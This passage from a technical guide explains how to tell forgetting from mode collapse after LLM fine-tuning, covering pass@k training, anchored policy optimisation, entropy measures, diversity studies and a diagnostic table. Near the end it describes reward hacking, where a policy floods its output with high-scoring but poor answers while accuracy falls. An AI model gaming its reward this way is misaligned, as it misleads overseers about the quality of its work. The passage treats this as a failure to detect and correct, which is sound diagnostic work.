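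### Training directly for pass@k

If users can check several answers, training can reward the model for getting at least one of them right. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) scores every possible set of k answers from the samples for a question, giving a set 1 if it contains a right answer and 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that include it. With eight samples and k = 4, the advantages are as follows.

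| Right answers out of eight | GRPO, right and wrong | Pass@4 training, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.52, −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.12, −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77, −1.29 | 0, 0 |

With five right answers, every set of four contains at least one, so training leaves the question alone.

Chen, Qin and colleagues expect a model trained this way to learn to write k different solutions. But the k answers are independent samples from one policy, so the model cannot plan them as a set. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that for a single question with success probability p,

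slope of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × slope of p

The two slopes point in the same direction, so pass@k training gives no extra reward for a second method on a question. In the earlier example with two correct answers at 0.3 and 0.2, it would follow the same path towards the leading answer as ordinary training, but it preserves variety by slowing down sooner. At k = 8, the factor is 5.6 for a question the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time.

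Across questions, though, mixing methods can raise pass@k. Suppose half the problems can be solved only with algebra and half only with geometry, and the model cannot tell which is which. Its pass@1 is 50% whatever mixture it uses. Its pass@2 is 50% if it always uses algebra and 75% if it picks one of the two methods at random for each attempt.

Pass@k training helped a smaller model most. On a collection of logic and number puzzles, ordinary RL brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 12.9% on pass@1 and 21.3% on pass@k, while pass@k training brought it to 17.9% and 29.8%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pass@k training raised pass@k from 56.0% to 57.4% but lowered pass@1 from 45.2% to 44.5%. A further stage of ordinary RL then raised pass@1 to 30.8% for the smaller model and 46.8% for the larger one. Pass@k training also kept entropy higher, and on mazes it made the model's wrong answers more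 varied.

Barakat and colleagues explain why pass@k training can lower pass@1, the average accuracy on one attempt. The model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that helps with a hard question may hurt an easy one. Pass@k training gives hard questions more influence, and pass@1 falls if they conflict with the rest. This makes pass@k training risky for a system that must rely on its first answer.

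### Anchoring to what the base model finds plausible

Training against wrong answers can also narrow a policy. Suppose the model samples a wrong token that had probability 0.2, and the two alternatives have probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. Pushing down the wrong token raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the more likely one gains seven times as much. An update that raises their scores by 0.7 and 0.1 increases the ratio of their probabilities from 7 to 12.8.

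Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, respond by changing the probability ratio ρ for tokens in wrong answers:

ρ(anchored) = 1.05ρ − 0.1 Σ π(k) / Σ π_ref(k)

The sums run over the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that point, excluding the sampled one. Training lowers ρ(anchored), which reduces the wrong token's probability and raises the total probability of these alternatives. Right answers get ordinary updates, so the model can still become confident in them, whereas a KL penalty would work against that confidence.

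Wang and colleagues chose eight tokens after checking 1,000 worked math solutions. The solution's next token was Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first choice 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. They conclude that a model that always takes its first choice loses 16% of valid reasoning paths. This overstates the loss, because a different token may just be another word for the same step.

They trained three models on mathematics. The table gives the average pass@1 over five tests, followed by the average pass@K. K was 256 for three of the tests and 16 for the other two.

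| Model | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4, 71.9 | 42.7, 70.6 | 37.8, 72.9 | 43.6, 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7, 77.0 | 48.7, 76.6 | 44.5, 75.1 | 50.7, 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8, 55.1 | 25.1, 43.8 | 22.0, 47.0 | 25.5, 47.1 |

Anchoring beat GRPO on both measures for every model. On Llama, it recovered only 3.3 of the 11.3 points of coverage that GRPO lost. The KL penalty recovered about as much but lowered accuracy.

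The formula depends only on the total probability of the plausible tokens, so a policy that puts all of that probability on one of them scores as well as one that spreads it out. Anchoring can therefore keep a model from drifting into implausible text, but it does not directly reward a balance between methods.

### What entropy leaves out

Token-level entropy is a poor measure of how many ways a model can solve a problem, because wording contributes far more to it than method does. Suppose a model writes solutions of 500 tokens and chooses evenly between two synonyms at 20 points. Those choices add 13.9 nats to the entropy of the whole solution, while an even choice between algebra and geometry adds only 0.69. If the model drops geometry altogether, its token-level entropy falls by only 0.0014 nats per token, too little to notice on a training chart.

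Entropy and the variety of answers can also move in opposite directions. ProRL's token-level entropy rose while its final answers became less varied, and Cheng and colleagues' method lowered entropy while raising pass@k on most tests. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level their methods maintained.

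Some entropy is lost because the policy is learning, so a remedy that prevented the whole fall would also prevent the learning. In the example with two correct answers at probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, entropy starts at 1.03 nats if we count all wrong answers as one. By the time ordinary training reaches 99.9% accuracy, the leading answer makes up 93% of the correct output and entropy is 0.26 nats. If the policy had reached the same accuracy but kept the original 3 to 2 mixture, its entropy would be 0.68 nats. So 0.35 nats of the fall come from dropping wrong answers, and 0.42 from losing variety among right ones.

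The experiments above support different conclusions about entropy and about the range of problems a model can solve.

| Remedy | Token-level entropy | Problems solved in many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Higher, but prone to explode | Little consistent change from GRPO |
| Clip-higher | Higher | No separate pass@k result |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Much higher | No pass@k result, only accuracy per attempt |
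| Entropy-shaped advantages | Lower | More on most tests |
| Pass@k training | Higher | More, especially for the smaller model |
| Support anchoring | Slightly higher | More than GRPO on average |

Remedies that raise pass@k may not increase the number of distinct solutions to a given problem. Among them, support anchoring has the strongest evidence of an increase, but that evidence is indirect. It slightly reduced the average similarity in meaning between Llama's answers, from 0.314 to 0.297, but that measure includes wrong answers. Inverse probability scaling has more direct evidence, from counts of valid solutions, but only on small artificial problems.

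## How to tell forgetting from mode collapse

The last stage of a damaged model's training doesn't reliably show whether the problem is forgetting or mode collapse. Engineers often suspect forgetting after SFT and mode collapse after RL, but RL can cause forgetting too, as it did in models that process images. This rule also assumes that RL narrows a model's answers and SFT does not. Slocum and colleagues make this claim in a presentation of their work, writing that the loss of diversity under RLHF and direct preference optimisation "does not occur for SFT models".

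### Which stage reduces variety

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a blog post, disputed the claim early. It compared an OpenAI base model with one trained by SFT and one trained by RLHF. On one prompt, the RLHF model did not show the collapse onto the number 97 that others had blamed on RLHF. A few prompts cannot settle the question, especially when the models differ in more than one stage of training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured each step of a controlled training pipeline. SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of single-token predictions and the variety of whole answers, so the stage responsible for mode collapse may depend on which kind of variety is measured.

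Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the variety of answers from 13 published versions of Olmo 3, a model with seven billion weights. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The versions belong to three lines of training that share a pretrained model. The Think line had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, then direct preference optimisation, then RL. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its SFT and had further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then preference optimisation and RL. The RL-Zero line went straight from pretraining to RL. The table gives the percentage of the pretrained model's variety that remained after each stage.

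| Line of training | After SFT | After direct preference optimisation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | None | 93 |

SFT on the two teachers' answers caused the largest loss of variety in the study. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model, so its own SFT raised variety from 38% to 62%, the largest rise. Whether SFT reduced or increased variety therefore depended on the examples.

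The evidence that RL is harmless is weaker. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model. RL had taught them little there, and training that barely changes a model can't narrow it much. In the other two lines, RL came last, when most of the variety had already gone. Even so, the Instruct line's RL stage removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues may also have overestimated the loss from the Think line's SFT, because they deleted the model's reasoning before comparing its answers, so answers that reached the same conclusion by different routes could look alike.

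In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared RL with SFT directly and found that RL narrowed answers more. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school mathematics problems, with three runs of GRPO without a KL penalty and three of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight. The number of different final answers in 32 attempts at each problem fell by 1.30 with GRPO and rose by 0.56 with SFT. Part of this gap came from wrong answers, since GRPO made the model more accurate and SFT made it slightly less accurate. Among correct solutions, the wording was still about 15% less varied after GRPO.

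Here the SFT examples came from the model itself. SFT can narrow a model severely when the examples come from elsewhere and the model trains on them many times. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes on rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Across 100 solutions to each test problem, later checkpoints gave fewer distinct answers and used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that RL after such SFT did not restore pass@k. The effect was milder in a larger model trained on a broad collection of mathematics, science and programming, where pass@k still rose, but more slowly.

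*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows how the same method can produce opposite results. It measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match:

C = Σ p²

The hypothetical model that tells five jokes equally often has a C of 0.20, so two requests produce the same joke a fifth of the time. After the model collapses, C rises to 0.92. The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the C of the people it is supposed to imitate. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

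The researchers tested four small chat models on three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 before further training. SFT on real survey responses brought all four within 10% of the human rate on every survey after more than about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human rate. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that rate, but a little SFT pushed its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data brought it back.

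Sampling error helps explain this. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but because the training sets are small, half of the fitted models learn a 70/30 split and the other half learn a 30/70 split. The models are right on average, but each has a C of 0.58 instead of 0.50. Errors of this kind always increase C. The model's starting point can raise or lower C, so SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow or widen.

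Every method narrows the model if the training examples support only one side of a question. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. For each of six value pairs, they trained one copy towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Under all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side when they were not asked to favour either side. With SFT, they chose it on nearly all new questions before the end of the first pass through the training data.

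The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, which is closer to forgetting than to collapse. To test whether a model could no longer do this or would not, Dierking and colleagues showed it both answers and asked which one expressed the opposing value. On most questions where the instruction failed, the model also could not pick the right answer. Brief SFT on such recognition questions raised Llama-3.1's success at both tasks from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained preference. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be practice with the format. Still, the model seems to have kept the skill and regained access to it after a few updates.

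Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL says little about how varied its outputs will be unless the training examples are also known. SFT moves the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its examples, which may be lower or higher than it was before training. Too few examples, or too many passes through them, can reduce the variety further. RL's basic objective does not protect variety, but a short or ineffective run may leave most of it intact.

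### Testing the model before and after

To diagnose the problem, the engineer must test the model just before and just after the suspect run. One test measures accuracy on tasks outside the training data, and the other draws many samples for each prompt on the trained task. The invented results below show the main patterns. "Distinct answers" is the average number of answers per prompt, out of 20 samples, that differ in method or result. The other columns are percentages.

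| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Distinct answers in 20 | Off-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 85 | 14 | 70 |
| After forgetting | 60 | 88 | 13 | 52 |
| After mode collapse | 62 | 70 | 3 | 69 |
| After both | 63 | 68 | 3 | 50 |

All three trained models learned the new task about equally well, so pass@1 doesn't distinguish them. Forgetting shows up in the off-task score, which drops by 18 points in one model and 20 in another. Collapse shows up in the two middle columns. Allowing 63 extra attempts at each problem raises the share solved by 45 points for the base model but only 8 for the collapsed model, because the collapsed model's extra attempts mostly repeat its first.

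The drop from 70 to 69 in the collapsed model's off-task score is probably noise, because a score near 70% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Smaller tests are noisier. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

Results on off-task tests should also be reported separately, because averages can hide losses. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models separately on each of seven tasks, then ran nine other tests on each of the 14 resulting models. They counted a change of three points or more as real, since repeated runs of the same test could differ by about one point. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least that much and 41 stayed about level. Thirteen of the 14 models did worse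 on at least one test.

Comparing two trained models cannot replace testing the base model. On hard competition problems, Rath and colleagues' GRPO model beat their SFT model at one and two attempts, but the starting model scored higher than both. GRPO had done less damage than SFT, and its drop from the starting model was small enough to be chance.

The prompts, the sampling temperature and the limit on answer length should stay the same in both rounds of testing. A higher temperature spreads out the token probabilities, so it can make a collapsed model look varied. Repeated sampling on prompts outside the trained task is also useful, because a model can lose variety there too. In the Olmo 3 study, a model with little variety on one task tended to have little on the others.

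### Counting distinct correct solutions

A drop in entropy or in the number of distinct answers may only mean that the model makes fewer mistakes or words its solutions more uniformly.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these cases from collapse by counting methods among correct solutions only. They sample many solutions to a problem and discard those with a wrong final answer. A judge model then removes solutions that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The rest go into groups that share a core strategy. If q(z) is the share of the remaining solutions that use strategy z, the effective number of distinct correct solutions is

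N = exp( −Σ q(z) log q(z) )

N is the exponential of an entropy. Four equally common strategies give an N of 4, and a strategy that hardly ever appears adds almost nothing to N. Dividing N after training by N before training gives the share of variety that the model retained.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using algebra in 60% of its correct solutions and geometry in 40%. The table shows three ways training might change the model. All three would lower the entropy of its output, but only one would reduce the count.

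| Model | Accuracy | Algebra and geometry | Wording | Distinct correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60%, 40% | Varied | 1.96 |
| After plain learning | 95% | 60%, 40% | Varied | 1.96 |
| After its wording became uniform | 50% | 60%, 40% | Uniform | 1.96 |
| After mode collapse | 95% | 93%, 7% | Varied | 1.29 |

The collapsed model retains 66% of the original count. Real losses were smaller when Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with six RL methods. The model with three billion weights retained between 84% and almost 100% of its count, depending on the RL method, and the one with seven billion retained between 86% and 96%. With GRPO, the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 doubled from 36% to 72%, while it kept 90% of its count. RL methods that retained more tended to have a higher pass@64, but this link is tentative because the study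 tested only five or six methods per model and ran each once. If the base model solves a problem in only one way, there are no alternative ways to lose, so an average over many such problems may understate the loss on the rest.

Comparing the number of distinct methods before and after training requires equal numbers of correct solutions. With 64 samples per problem, a model with 40% accuracy produces about 26 correct solutions and one with 62% produces about 40. The larger set is more likely to contain a rare method, which would hide some of the collapse. Drawing 20 correct solutions at random from each set corrects for the difference in size. On problems that the base model almost never solves, the count is useless without many more samples.

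A simpler version leaves out the grouping and measures how much correct answers differ in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks with checkable answers, and compared the loss of variety among correct answers with the loss among all answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the two programming tests. Much of what looks like collapse in code may therefore be the model writing fewer faulty programs.

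In games and other tasks with a short list of options, the engineer can calculate how much a policy's entropy has to fall as it learns. Suppose a position offers four equally good moves and six bad ones. An untrained policy that picks among all ten at random has an entropy of 2.30 nats. If it learns to make a good move 90% of the time, its entropy can be at most 1.75 nats, which it reaches when the good moves are equally likely and so are the bad ones. If it still makes a good move 90% of the time but always the same one, its entropy falls to 0.50 nats. The fall from 2.30 to 1.75 is due to learning, and the further fall to 0.50 is due to collapse. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with this kind of maximum during SFT on games. In most runs, variety fell steeply in the first few passes through the data, faster than accuracy rose and further than the gain in accuracy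 required.

### Why scores for single answers miss collapse

Most quality tests score one answer to each prompt and average the scores, which, like expected reward, doesn't measure variety. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing test, a judge model preferred stories from the fully trained Think and Instruct models over the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

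Test accuracy can stay level while outputs become much less varied. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

Pass@64 is more sensitive, but as Rath and colleagues point out, it depends only on how often attempts succeed, not on how the correct ones differ. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time by one method has the same pass@k on that problem as a model that solves it by ten methods, each 6% of the time. Rath and colleagues' GRPO and SFT models had almost identical pass@32 scores, 96.9% and 97.2%, although one model's correct solutions were more varied than the other's.

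Measures of variety can also miss collapse if they capture only wording. On creative writing, the Think model's variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on Karouzos and colleagues' scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories became less varied in their emotional course and their openings, even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. An engineer therefore has to decide which differences matter to users before choosing a measure, and should read a few dozen samples to check the measure.

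### Failures that look similar

Three other problems can resemble forgetting or collapse, and the usual remedies do little for them.

In a stalled run, the reward stops improving because the answers in nearly every group all get the same score, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. Reading one group of answers usually shows whether a flat reward curve is due to collapse. Answers that are wrong in many different ways suggest the problems are too hard or the scoring program cannot read the answers. Nearly identical answers suggest collapse, and varied answers that are all correct mean the model has learned the problem. For a reward stuck at zero, Verma recommends checking the spread of rewards within groups, the program that extracts the final answer, and the reward for correct formatting.

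A stalled run can also look like sudden forgetting. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Meanwhile, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95% to 1%. The model may still have been able to solve the problems, but it had stopped finishing its answers. Almost every answer then scored zero, so most updates contained no signal that could help it recover.

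A model can also appear to have forgotten or collapsed when it answers every question in the format of its fine-tuning data and the scoring program rejects answers that may be right. The off-task score falls, as in forgetting, and the answers all look alike, as in collapse. This caused some of the apparent forgetting in the models that Harmon and colleagues tested. To check for it, the engineer can have a person or a second model grade the content alone, and can repeat the question with explicit instructions about the format. If the score recovers, the model has kept the ability. Rath and colleagues ruled out the opposite error, a false gain from better formatting, by showing that the shares of unfinished and badly formatted answers hardly changed during their GRPO runs.

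The third problem is reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good and produces them constantly. If a program that scores jokes overrates any joke about a cat, RL will fill the model's output with cat jokes, funny or not. This resembles mode collapse, but the joke a collapsed model repeats is still a good one. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To distinguish the two, engineers can have people, or a scorer that wasn't used in training, rate the outputs. If the problem is reward hacking, the engineer has to correct the reward first, because an entropy bonus would only produce a wider range of bad jokes.

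A programming error can also damage a model while the training curves look normal. Bajaj describes a one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used training library, that gave GRPO the wrong gradients while the loss went down as usual. If none of the tests explains the damage, the training code is the next thing to check.

### Symptoms, tests and first remedies

One run can show several of these symptoms. It makes sense to rule out a stalled run, a format problem and reward hacking first, because each distorts the scores that the other tests depend on.

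| Symptom | Test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays flat | Share of groups with mixed rewards, and a reading of one group | Fix the answer extractor, or choose problems the model sometimes solves |
| Off-task answers follow the fine-tuning format | Grade the content alone, and ask again with an explicit format | State the format in the prompt, then add examples in other formats |
| Reward rises while quality falls | Ratings from people or an independent scorer | Correct the reward and restart from an earlier copy |
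| Off-task scores fall and variety holds | Each off-task test separately, before and after | After SFT, a lower learning rate; after RL, a penalty for changes on other text |
| Distinct answers become fewer, but distinct correct solutions do not | Count of distinct correct solutions | None, since the model has learned |
| Distinct correct solutions become fewer after SFT | The same count, and the variety of the training examples | Fewer passes and examples from more sources, or an average with an early copy from the same run |
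| Distinct correct solutions become fewer after RL | The same count on copies saved during the run | An earlier copy, then pass@k training or support anchoring |
| One view dominates, and the model cannot argue for another on request | Questions that ask which answer expresses the other view | Brief SFT on such questions |
| Off-task scores and distinct correct solutions both fall | Both sets of tests on copies saved during the run | The last copy that passes both, then a gentler run from there |
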